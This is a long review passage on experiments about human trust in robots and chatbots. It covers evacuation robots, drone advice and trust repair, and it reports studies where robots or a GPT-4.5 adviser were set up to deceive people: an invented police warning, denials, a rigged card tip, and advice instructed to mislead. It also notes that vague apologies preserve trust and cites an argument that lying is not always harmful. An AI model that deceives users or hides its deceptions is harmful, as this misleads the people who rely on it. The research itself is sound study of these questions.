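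Other follow-up work addresses different questions. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a physical experiment with nearly 70 people so far, who could follow robots to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they came. The researchers planned to test how people would respond if the robots changed their directions halfway or if actors posing as other evacuees ignored the robots. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) repeats the claim that people tend to follow a robot regardless of its prior mistakes, but concedes that the earlier experiments left many factors unexplored.

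The claim that a robot's visible mistake makes no difference to whether people follow it in a fire still depends largely on 13 people, and an independent team repeating the original comparison with a real robot and real smoke would provide much better evidence. When Wagner reviewed the field in 2021, he knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own group's research that used a physical robot and human participants, and in it the robot influenced about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The conditions were too different for this to count as a failed replication, but it does suggest that people don't automatically follow robots out of buildings. Wagner also writes that his group's attempts to confirm its simulation results in physical experiments had "mixed results".

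Staged emergencies have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants know they are in an experiment, so researchers have to convince them of the danger, but ethics boards will not allow real danger. Word also spreads quickly around a university, so Wagner advises running such experiments over only a few days and nights. Participants in a staged fire always have to deal with the robot, whereas people in real buildings often stay where they are because they assume the alarm is false. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993.

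Students visiting a building for an experiment may also behave differently from people who work there and know the stairs. A student sample can still show whether an earlier mistake makes a difference if researchers randomly assign people to the faulty and competent robots, but it can't show what share of office workers or hospital patients would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. The 2016 experiment is best read as proof that people sometimes follow a robot they have seen fail.

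### Changing one's mind on random advice

In two experiments, Colin Holbrook and his colleagues at the University of California, Merced, gave people simulated control of an armed drone (UC Merced, *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, 2024). Unlike the evacuation experiments, these recorded people's decisions both before and after a robot gave its opinion.

Each participant saw eight photographs of targets, one after another, for less than a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the target as an ally or an enemy. One of the targets then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it was an ally or an enemy and choose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant had two chances to confirm or change the decision while the robot made further comments, such as "I hope you are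 right". The researchers had told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, but not that its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. When it agreed, they nearly always kept their answer and felt significantly more confident in it, although its agreement was no more reliable than its disagreement. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final answers.

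A simple calculation shows how following random advice can do this much damage. Suppose the robot disagrees half the time, and people then switch two-thirds of the time, whether or not their first answer was right. Their accuracy stays at 70% when the robot agrees. When it disagrees, it becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.70 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.30 \approx 0.43$$

This works out to about 57% overall. The reported 50% is somewhat lower, so the robot may have disagreed more than half the time, or the 50% may mainly describe the cases where it disagreed. Either way, the participants would have done better to ignore the robot.

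But they had no way of knowing this, because they did not learn whether their final choices were correct. They never saw the robot fail, and they couldn't tell how good their own memory was either. A warning that a robot could be wrong is also true of one that is right 95% of the time. A participant who thought he was right seven times in ten and the robot nine times in ten should have switched to the robot's answer whenever the two disagreed. The experiment shows that a general warning does little to stop people from following confident advice on a hard question, but not that they would keep following it after watching the robot get several answers wrong.

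To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In later interviews and surveys, participants indicated that they had taken their decisions seriously, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the switching. Some of it may have been politeness, as the robot thanked people for changing their minds. But a human-looking robot had only marginally more influence than box-like ones on a screen, which people also obeyed about two-thirds of the time, so any such politeness seems to have depended little on the robot looking human.

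### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

In the drone experiments, people saw something for less than a second and were unsure what it was. A robot may also contradict something a person has known for months. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from a fictional user's point of view. The robot says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that it is due at 5 p.m. The participants imagined themselves as the user and chose when to take the medication.

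Of the 166 participants who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. Participants then wrote down possible reasons for the discrepancy and picked the most likely one. The table shows, for each of the four most common kinds of reason, how many of those who gave it had chosen the robot's time.

| Likeliest reason for the discrepancy | Participants | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
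| The clocks had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot malfunctioned or had wrong information | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-trust the robot, because many followed it despite suspecting a malfunction or interference. The table shows that sixteen people chose the robot's time even though they thought the robot was the most likely source of the mistake. But people who suspected either problem were much less willing to follow the robot than people who blamed the user. More than half of those who blamed the robot went against it, as did nearly two-thirds of those who suspected interference.

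Interference is the closest this experiment comes to deception, although participants mostly had innocent interference in mind, such as a child playing with the settings. The rows for malfunction and interference differ by only four people out of 35, which could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that people forgive a malfunction more easily than interference.

The order of the questions is a bigger problem. Participants chose a time first and explained the discrepancy afterwards, so some may have picked an explanation to suit their choice. For example, someone who had decided to take the pill at four had a motive to conclude that the user misremembered.

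For a fairer test of whether the explanation affects the choice, the researchers randomly assigned people to a robot that simply repeated its information or one that explained itself and showed its records when the user objected. The robot's explanations had a large effect on whom people blamed, but changed their decisions much less, if at all. Half of those who saw the uninformative robot blamed the user, compared with 22% of those who saw the informative one. The share who thought that someone else had changed the information rose from 5% to 35%. Among those who chose one of the two times, 73% followed the uninformative robot and 63% followed the informative one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

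Nobody in this experiment learned that the robot was wrong, and watching a video put no one's health at risk. The participants also couldn't look at the box or ring the pharmacist, as a sensible patient would. The result shows that people often trust a machine's records over a memory. Many participants had some justification for this, since people misremember times and keeping track of them was the robot's job.

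### Errors by an expressive robot

Pepper is a commercial humanoid robot designed to be expressive and recognise emotions. In an experiment published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with it. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes how they first chatted with Pepper about subjects such as travel and music and worked with it on decisions. Later, Pepper began to interrupt them, drift off topic and give illogical reasons. It nodded, gestured and made eye contact while talking to some participants, and said exactly the same words to the others without moving.

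Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, write that errors damaged trust and reduced the robot's influence on decisions whether or not it was expressive. They say expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The university emphasizes a different point, that trust fell faster and further when the expressive robot made mistakes. But the evidence for this extra loss of trust is clearer in the brain measurements than in how people treated the robot's advice.

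Ayaz and colleagues used a sensor on the forehead to record activity in two regions at the front of the brain. One helps people notice when something breaks their expectations, and the other helps them infer what someone else intends. When the expressive robot made mistakes, activity rose in both regions and the two worked together more closely. This coordinated activity predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less willingness to take the robot's advice. The researchers did not find this coordinated activity in people who talked to the motionless robot.

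They interpret this as a shift from seeing a technical malfunction to seeing a social violation, like one between people. If they are right, a robot's manner can influence whether people attribute a failure to its competence or its character, even when its words are the same. However, the brain and hormone findings are correlations, and oxytocin is better known for its role in bonding, so the interpretation needs more support. All the participants were young men, and researchers have yet to test women or other robots.

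People became less willing to take Pepper's advice after it made mistakes, whereas people in the staged fire followed a robot that had got lost. Several differences could explain this. The people Pepper advised had plenty of time, heard no alarm and could make the decisions themselves. Pepper also made its mistakes in the same conversation as it gave advice, but the guide robot got lost before the emergency started. When the guide robot made obvious errors during the emergency, people did begin to question it. A failure may reduce trust more when it happens in the task for which a person currently needs the robot. Salem and colleagues' home companion robot fits this explanation less well, since its faults hardly affected whether people did as it asked, though they may have complied out of curiosity about its unusual requests.

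### How trust recovers after an error

Researchers usually test four ways for a robot to repair trust, which are expected to work differently. An apology invites forgiveness, an explanation tells people what caused the mistake, a promise turns their attention to future performance, and a denial shifts the blame. Esterwood points out that denials largely rely on inaccurate information, so a robot that denies its own mistake is also deceiving people.

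He tested these repairs in a virtual warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes, one at a time, and a person checked whether the serial number on each matched the number on a display. The team gained a point for every correct box it processed and lost one for every incorrect box, and wrong picks also wasted time. After three wrong picks, none of the repairs had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective, and the other three repairs were about equally effective.

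People thought less of the robot's integrity even though picking the wrong box is not dishonest. They may not separate competence from honesty as clearly as the definitions do, or they may have started to doubt a robot that kept apologising and then made the same mistake again. Esterwood also found that apologies, denials and promises from a human-like robot left people with a lower opinion of its integrity than the same statements from a machine-like one.

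Trust may have failed to recover partly because the game moved so quickly. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that people may not have had time to recover before the next violation. Esterwood notes that he measured trustworthiness only once, so he could not follow how it changed from one mistake to the next. In another experiment, he measured trust after each mistake, and repairs had a significant effect only after the second mistake.

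Webb and colleagues gave people more time. In their computer game, 38 people fought fires in a building alongside a robot, and some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. Half the players read only "I'm busy", while the others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first, which was true. The robot came to help after 30 seconds and didn't refuse again.

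Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. Just after the refusal, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among those who got no explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who did, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end, players who got the explanation had regained nearly all the trust they had lost, reaching 7.89, while the others had regained about half, reaching 6.21.

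Results from a longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, were less encouraging. Average scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 points with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are so close that they show little about the explanation's value. The robot was also working properly when it refused and had put someone else first, so players might have doubted its commitment to the team more than its ability. The experiment shows that trust can recover over several minutes of good behaviour, but people may find a sound reason for refusing easier to accept than an explanation of a mistake.

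Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, studied how trust recovered after actual failures. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks that resembled construction work. The robot fetched foam blocks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. In each task, the robot succeeded once and then failed. After each failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

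Trust in the robot was 76.5 out of 100 after it successfully delivered material, fell to 57.0 after the failure, and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The apology appeared to restore 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received an apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one.

Answers to individual questions suggest that people mostly went back to liking the robot. After the failed delivery, ratings of how friendly and communicative it was recovered to above where they had started, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is probably sensible, because the apology was polite but gave no evidence that the robot could navigate better. When the robot succeeded at the next task, overall trust rose to 74.2, close to its earlier peak. That success raised trust about as much as the apology had, and it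 was better evidence that the robot could do the work.

Naderi and colleagues also asked participants after each task whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar one. After one failure, 90% said they would, but after two only 63% did. Those who said no after the second failure often explained that two errors in two simple tasks were too many for construction work. The question was hypothetical, so fewer might have agreed if they had been paying for the robot's time or standing under its load.

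Willingness fell much more than trust did. Average trust, measured at the end of each task after the apology and a pause to reflect, fell from 65.2 to 61.0. A small drop in trust is enough to change the answer from yes to no for people who are already close to giving up on a robot. The robot's success rate was the same at both questions, with one success and one failure by the first and two of each by the second. But a second failure makes it harder to believe that the first was bad luck.

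## Experiments with robots that lie or break promises

A robot that gets lost can win back some trust by finding its way the next time. Trust may be harder to regain after a robot lies, because people judge ability and honesty by different evidence. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati explain the difference with two examples in *I Don’t Believe You*. A mathematician who solves a very difficult problem keeps her reputation if she later makes a mistake in addition, but people remember a student for the one exam in which he cheated, even if he took many others honestly. Solving the problem is good evidence of ability because an incompetent person could not have done it, whereas honest behaviour is weaker evidence of integrity because cheats also behave honestly most of the time.

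If people judge robots this way, one exposed lie should reduce trust more than one error does, and later good behaviour should restore less of that trust. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by having robots invent a police check, break a promise, take a risk with someone's safety or give a ruinous gambling tip. But they have mostly measured what people thought of the robot afterwards, and very rarely whether people took its advice again.

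### The invented police warning

In 2023, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard published an experiment much like the example of the driving assistant that invents a police check. Participants had to rush a friend to hospital in a simulated car. As they set off, a robotic assistant reported police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police. The experiment had 341 participants online and 20 in person, and another 100 people made the online drive without an assistant.

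In person, nine drivers (45%) kept to the speed limit. Online, 31% did, compared with 11% of those who had no assistant. According to a review by Esposito and colleagues, the in-person drivers who obeyed said they did so because the assistant seemed to know more about the situation than they did.

Rogers and colleagues reported that people were 3.5 times as likely not to speed when the assistant advised them. That figure is probably a ratio of odds, because the online shares of 31% and 11% differ by a factor of only 2.8, while the odds, 31 to 69 and 11 to 89, differ by a factor of about 3.6. The effect is large on either measure, but it describes trust before the lie was exposed. When the drivers chose their speed, they had no evidence that the assistant was lying, so slowing down was a reasonable response to a plausible warning about police. Their choice can't show what they would do once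 they knew the warning was false.

After the drive, the assistant gave each participant one of five replies. Three admitted the deception: one briefly apologized for it, one made an emotional plea for forgiveness, and one said the assistant had lied because it feared the participant would drive recklessly. The other two did not admit it; one was just "I am sorry", and the other contained no apology. Participants rated their trust in the assistant before the drive and again after the reply.

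Trust fell no matter what the assistant replied, and no reply fully restored it. Among online participants, a plain "I am sorry" repaired trust best. Only 20 people took part in person, so about four heard each reply, which is far too few to compare the replies.

Esposito and colleagues describe this result confusingly. They write that the bare apology left trust lower than the other replies did, but their table of findings lists a lower change in trust, which could mean a smaller loss. They also write that 11% of the people who drove without an assistant exceeded the limit, but that would mean the assistant had made speeding far more common.

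The bare apology probably did well because it didn't admit that the assistant had meant to mislead people. Everyone knew by then that the police warning was false, but those who read no admission could still suppose that the assistant's sensors had made a mistake. The short apology and the bare one differ in little except this admission, so comparing them is the closest the experiment comes to separating the effect of a lie on trust from the effect of a falsehood. The result fits the idea that trust survives when people mistake a lie for a malfunction. But the reply without an apology admitted nothing either, and it did worse than the bare apology, so either the words of regret also helped or people found the lack of any answer evasive.

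The people with the least complete account of what had happened therefore kept the most trust. This also gives manufacturers that want to keep customers a reason to have their machines apologise vaguely.

Nobody drove again after the reply, so the researchers did not measure whether people would obey a second warning. The fall in trust is weak evidence of whether they would, because a driver who has lost much of his confidence in the assistant may still think it worth slowing down if doing so is a minor inconvenience and a police stop would have serious consequences.

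The purpose of the lie may also have softened its effect, since the assistant was trying to keep a worried driver safe. Rogers (2024) argues in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* that lying is not always harmful, and that a robot designed to learn social behaviour from people may learn to lie where people would. But Esposito and colleagues class the police warning as a lie that neither helped nor harmed the driver. Participants could reasonably have seen it either way. Someone who thought the assistant had lied for her own good might have rated it as less honest but no less concerned for her, and would have had less reason to fear its next lie than someone whose assistant had lied to sell her something.

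### A broken promise in a game

In 2019, Sebo and colleagues tested how people act toward a robot that has wronged them. In the experiment, 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each player shot at asteroids for points in ten one-minute rounds, and the researchers arranged for the human and the robot to win five rounds each. Players occasionally received a bonus, which they could use either to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Blasting earned participants about 90 points on average and freezing only about 58, so freezing mainly served to frustrate the opponent.

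Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but it froze them anyway during that round. With half the participants, it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which presented the broken promise as a competence violation. With the other half, it celebrated with "Yes! You're immobilized!", which presented it as an integrity violation. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, the participant received a bonus and could take revenge.

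| How Echo reacted, and what it said after the round | Share who froze Echo at the first chance |
|---|---|
| "Wrong button", then an apology | 14% |
| "Wrong button", then a denial | 29% |
| Celebration, then an apology | 30% |
| Celebration, then a denial | 60% |

Each row describes only 20 or 21 people, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the differences are large. The share who retaliated rose from 21% to 45% when the robot celebrated instead of claiming a mistake, and from 22% to 44% when it issued a denial instead of an apology. People were more likely to retaliate when the robot seemed to have wronged them on purpose, even though it had done the same thing to everyone.

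Their anger had faded by the second bonus, two rounds later, when those who had seen Echo celebrate were no longer significantly more likely to freeze it. Over the whole game, 50 of the 82 never froze it, 12 did so once and then stopped, and 11 did so every time. An experiment that gave people only one chance to respond could easily make a brief wish for revenge look like a lasting loss of trust.

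Participants also rated their trust in Echo on a seven-point scale after the game. Trust was highest, at 3.54, when Echo had claimed a mistake and apologised. It was 2.73 when Echo had claimed a mistake and then denied responsibility, and 2.88 when it had celebrated and then apologised. Participants who saw Echo celebrate and then deny everything retaliated most by far, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from any other group's. Those who retaliated at the first chance tended to give lower ratings, but the correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was a gut reaction, whereas the questionnaire gave people time to reflect.

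Echo's denial after the celebration was an obvious lie, since participants had just heard it gloat. Even so, people who heard the denial agreed less strongly that Echo had lied to them than people who heard it celebrate and apologise (5.05 against 6.50 on a seven-point scale). As in the driving experiment, people seem to have been surer of the deception when the robot admitted it. Those who were surer that Echo had lied also trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.56.

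Admitting a deliberate wrong can also backfire between people. Sebo and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Peter Kim and others, who showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted him more after an apology if he seemed not to have known the tax code, and more after a denial if he seemed to have done it on purpose. The results with Echo ran in the same direction, but only the advantage of apologising for a mistake was clear. Kim and colleagues also found that a denial later exposed as a lie leaves less trust than an apology would have. This is a particular risk for a machine that keeps logs, because anyone who can read them can check its denial.

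Some participants kept a promise to Echo after it had broken their trust. Twenty agreed that they had promised not to freeze it, and several had made the promise aloud during the game. Of the twenty, 90% never froze Echo, compared with 52% of the other participants, and they also rated it as more trustworthy. Participants were not randomly assigned to make a promise, so those who did may already have been more trusting, as Sebo and colleagues suggest. They may also have felt bound by their promise, in which case keeping it is evidence of their honesty but only weak evidence that they trusted the robot.

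The rest of the game doesn't measure reliance on Echo either. Participants could forgo revenge and blast asteroids without believing anything Echo told them. Most mentioned strategy when they explained their choices, and blasting earned more points. The experiment is good evidence that an apparent motive makes people angrier with a robot, but it doesn't show whether they would have followed its advice.

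### An error or a deliberate risk

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues compared the two kinds of violation in a task closer to taking advice. They analysed the ratings of 44 students who played military scouts in a video game. A partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way through a forest or a deserted village and used a sensor to detect explosives. The partner first announced that it had steered them safely around an explosive. After its next instruction, there was an explosion a few metres ahead of the participant.

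In one mission, the partner then told participants that it had failed to advise them correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it told them that it had knowingly put them in danger by taking the quickest route because they were losing time. Every participant heard both explanations and rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points.

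| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sensor error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Sensor error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

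People's ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely when they learned that the danger came from an error. When they learned that it came from a choice, their integrity ratings did not recover and their benevolence ratings fell further. The partner caused no new harm between the last two ratings, so the explanations account for most of the difference. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people respond to a machine's purpose, when they learn it, as well as to the result.

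The recovery in ratings of ability is harder to justify. A partner that has just admitted its sensor is too weak to find explosives will probably miss the next one too, yet participants rated it more able after hearing this. A partner that took a deliberate risk might have a perfectly good sensor, and would be dangerous mainly when time was short. Participants raised their ratings of ability by about the same amount in both cases. Kox and colleagues noticed that some participants saw the partner and its sensor as separate and blamed only the sensor. That makes more sense for a soldier carrying a detector than for a robot with one built in. Participants may also have liked the admission of fault, which resembled an apology and was missing from the other explanation.

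Participants responded to the human and the robot in much the same way. However, each group had only 22 people and both partners were characters on a screen, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The partner that took the risk did not lie to participants. It put the mission before their safety without telling them first, then told them the truth about that priority. The results therefore apply to deception only if people respond similarly to any discovery that a machine was serving some other purpose. The experiment also can't show whether reliance changed, because the researchers had told participants to stay close to their partner throughout. Asked whether they would take the partner on another mission, participants gave average answers of 2.5 after a choice and about 3 after an error, a difference that was not statistically significant.

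*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), like *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, separates moral trust from trust in performance. It describes a Danish laboratory experiment in which a hidden operator controlled a humanoid robot about 30 centimetres tall, and participants filled in the same trust questionnaire after each of five stages. After the robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was just short of significance (p = 0.07), which doesn't show that performance trust held steady. Trust rose again after the robot tried to repair it.

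*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared attempts to repair trust with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood considers it "not practically meaningful". The driving experiment fits this fairly well, since only the bare apology differed clearly from saying nothing. The average might be small because it covers many kinds of breach. According to *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, an explanation that restores trust after an error can reduce it further after a deliberate act, so pooling the two would partly cancel the effects.

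Timing may also matter. Webb and colleagues cite a simulated evacuation in which more people followed a robot out of the building when it tried to repair their trust during the emergency than when it did so right after its mistake. An apology may influence behaviour more when it comes just as people are deciding whether to rely on the robot again. The drivers heard the apology at the end of the trip, when they had no more decisions to make.

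### One false tip after nine good ones

People can conclude that robots have deceived them even when the robots don't speak. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on a card game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. A tablet showed an ace and two kings face down and shuffled them, and the participant had to find the ace. One robot, the dealer, made shuffling movements and played against the participant. The other, the adviser, recommended a card by pressing a button with a small plastic arm. Whenever the participant won, the adviser bobbed up and down cheerfully and the dealer drooped.

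For half the participants, all ten tips were correct. For the other half, the first nine were correct, but the tenth, in a double-or-nothing round, was wrong, so they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and celebrated. Only one person in each group tested the adviser's recommendations, so nearly everyone seems to have relied on it up to the end.

In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 people who received the false tip brought up the robots' intentions, and nobody in the other group did. Sixteen of the 18 believed that the robots had worked together to deceive them. One complained that the adviser "kind of backstabbed me". Only two thought the adviser had made a mistake. The researchers had avoided asking directly about a plot so that they wouldn't suggest one.

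This seems to count against the idea that people don't attribute motives to machines, but these robots made a motive very easy to see. The dealer profited from the false tip, and the adviser celebrated with the dealer. Another experiment, included in a review by Esposito and colleagues, shows how much such cues matter. In that experiment, 73 students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either kept to the rules or cheated in one of two ways, both of which gave it an undeserved win. When the robot changed its hand after seeing the student's, students described a deliberate cheat who wanted to win. When it only announced the wrong result, they more often described a mistake or a fault in its programming.

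Most deceptive advice is more like the robot's wrong announcement than its changed hand. A false statement from a navigation system or a diagnostic robot involves no visible trick or celebration, and it usually benefits a company that isn't in the room. People may well mistake it for a fault, even if they would immediately recognise cheating at cards.

The people who lost their coins had good reason to suspect more than bad luck. An honest adviser that makes one random error in ten rounds has only a one in ten chance of making it in the last and most valuable round, while an adviser working for the dealer would choose that round to lie. The adviser's 90% accuracy was also a poor measure of its value, since its one false tip wiped out the winnings from the nine correct ones.

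The false tip also affected what people thought of robots in general. Those who received it had more negative attitudes on all three parts of a standard questionnaire, with large differences on two. In interviews, 15 of the 20 from this group who talked about robots in general were negative, compared with 1 of 22 in the other group. Some expected to be more suspicious of the next robot they met. The other five remained positive, and one expected to trust robots more with things like disaster relief.

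The evidence about how people judged the adviser is weaker than the paper suggests. People who received the false tip rated it less competent and less warm, but the difference in warmth (t = 1.8 with 46 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.08 on an ordinary two-sided test, not 0.05. The lower competence rating is also odd, because a robot that wins someone's confidence over nine rounds and betrays it in the tenth has deceived them skilfully. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that anger affected every judgement of the adviser.

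It is unclear how much of the anger came from the deception, because the people who felt deceived had also lost all their winnings, while the comparison group lost no coins by following the adviser. A third group that lost everything to a false tip, but saw the adviser droop as if disappointed, would have helped to separate the effect of betrayal from the effect of losing. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the game and acknowledge that the effect may have been temporary.

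If the effect is real, people's distrust may be as poorly calibrated as their trust. A desk lamp's deception is strong evidence about that lamp and some evidence about its maker's other products, but hardly any about a surgical robot. Someone who generalises from one bad experience might give up useful machines, yet still follow the one that deceived them when they had no alternative. The game ended with the false tip, so participants had no chance to accept or reject an eleventh.

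### What people did after a lie

People often seem to lose trust in a robot when they notice that it has deceived them. Esposito and colleagues searched two databases up to early 2024 and found 16 experiments on robots programmed to deceive people. The experiments' designs differed too much to pool the results. By their account, eight assessed trust or something close to it, such as credibility or honesty, and five of these found lower trust. In one of the five, the robot invented the police warning. In the others, it suggested wrong cards in a memory game, blamed a human partner for its own mistakes, or (in two experiments) moved as if heading for one target before turning to another.

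The three exceptions help to explain when trust survives. In one, a robot exercise coach talked as if it had feelings or preferences, and people rated it as more trustworthy than a coach that did not and did more exercises for it. But most participants thought it was either not deceptive at all or deceptive in an acceptable way, often because it was so obviously a machine. The experiment did little to expose a deception, so participants had little reason to lose trust.

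In another experiment, a robot refereed a whack-a-mole game for 24 students and secretly awarded close rounds to whoever had lost most often. Players found it hard to tell when the robot was doing this. Their trust fell when they went from honest to dishonest refereeing, and rose when the order was reversed. Those who grew suspicious also tended to agree that the robot was malfunctioning. After the researchers revealed the deception, players were no less willing to play again. Patients may not be as tolerant, since a lie that evens out a children's game is easy to forgive.

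The last of the three had 1,565 participants, more than half of the total across all 16 experiments. When a robot justified its behaviour in terms of what it wanted, people lost less moral trust in it and blamed it less, even if they disagreed with its decision. Esposito and colleagues count the robot's supposed wants as a further deception, since it has none.

Trust ratings don't measure whether people kept relying on the robot. According to the review's descriptions, four of the 16 experiments recorded relevant behaviour after people had a chance to see that the robot was misleading them.

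| Experiment | How the robot misled people | What they did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card game, 37 people | It suggested wrong cards | The more wrong suggestions it made, the less willing they were to accept later ones |
| Investment game, 14 people | It denied its own mistakes and blamed them | They entrusted it with fewer tokens |
| Guessing where a robot was heading, 51 people | It moved towards the wrong target first | They learned to see through exaggerated feints, but unpredictable ones kept them guessing |
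| Guessing where a robot was heading, 60 people | It used fixed or changing feints | Feints that changed went on fooling them better than fixed ones |

Only the memory game measured whether people took the robot's advice again, and suggesting a wrong card looks more like an error than a lie. In the investment game, people should have known that the robot was blaming them falsely, so the drop in tokens is more direct evidence about deception, but it comes from only 14 people. The two guessing experiments measured how well people predicted an opponent. People who kept guessing wrong may have distrusted the robot completely but been unable to work out what it would do.

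This limited evidence suggests that people rely less on a robot once they catch it deceiving them. None of the four experiments supports the claim that people rely on it as much as before. But they don't show whether reliance drops as far as it should, because none compared people's behaviour with what the robot's record would have justified.

The review also leaves out relevant work, because Esposito and colleagues included only studies that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive. Researchers often publish very similar experiments as studies of broken promises or trust violations. The asteroid game, for instance, is not among the 16 studies. Adding it, the military game and the crooked card game would change little, though, because they measured revenge, ratings and attitudes.

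The best-known figure in this literature is the 45% of drivers who obeyed the robot and kept to the speed limit. They learned only afterward that it had lied to them. Their trust then fell, and nobody knows how many would have slowed down again. The figure is easy to misread as the share of people who obeyed a robot they knew had lied, because it comes from the same experiment as the apologies.

A second drive would show how much influence the assistant keeps after drivers learn that it lied. After the first trip, the experimenters could tell some drivers that the sensors had failed and others that the assistant had lied to slow them down. A third group would have received a true warning on the first trip. The assistant would then warn everyone of police again. If the drivers who knew about the lie slowed down as often as those who had received a true warning, the assistant would have lost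 none of its influence. If only about 11% did, as among people without an assistant, it would have lost all of it. Comparing them with the drivers who had been told of a sensor failure would show whether the motive mattered. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 31% to 20%, the experiment would need about 240 drivers in each group, whereas Rogers and colleagues had about 70 for each of their five replies.

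## Experiments with chatbots that repeatedly give false advice

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had people consult the same chatbot five times in a row. Some participants learned after each conversation that the chatbot had argued for the wrong answer, and then had to decide whether to take its advice again.

### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions on their own, each with two possible answers. Half were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One was which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates forwards. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of 90 people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

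Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a messaging window and answered each one again. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged a little over one. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. It had hidden instructions to argue for a given answer and build rapport, and it was allowed to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

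The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the correct answer all four times with some participants, twice with others, and never with the rest. In the first two experiments, the researchers picked four questions that the participant had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, as did one that was always wrong, so participants could not tell the two apart by counting disagreements.

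In the fifth conversation, the adviser disagreed with everyone, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some people might have switched without any advice, especially if they had been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

where $c$ is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no confidence at all switches half the time. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, since no group simply reconsidered its answers without an adviser.

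### Following an adviser that has been wrong four times

The first two experiments differed only in whether participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. The 123 psychology students in the first did, and the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was one that the participant felt unsure about, and confidence in the initial answer averaged 21% in the first experiment and 23% in the second. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on that question.

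| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Participants who received feedback clearly took the adviser's record into account. But even after seeing it get its first four answers wrong, 61% accepted its fifth, significantly more than the 40% or so expected by chance. This is residual trust measured by behavior, which the driving experiment could not show. However, the feedback told participants only that the answers were false. They did not learn until the end of the study that the adviser had been instructed to mislead them.

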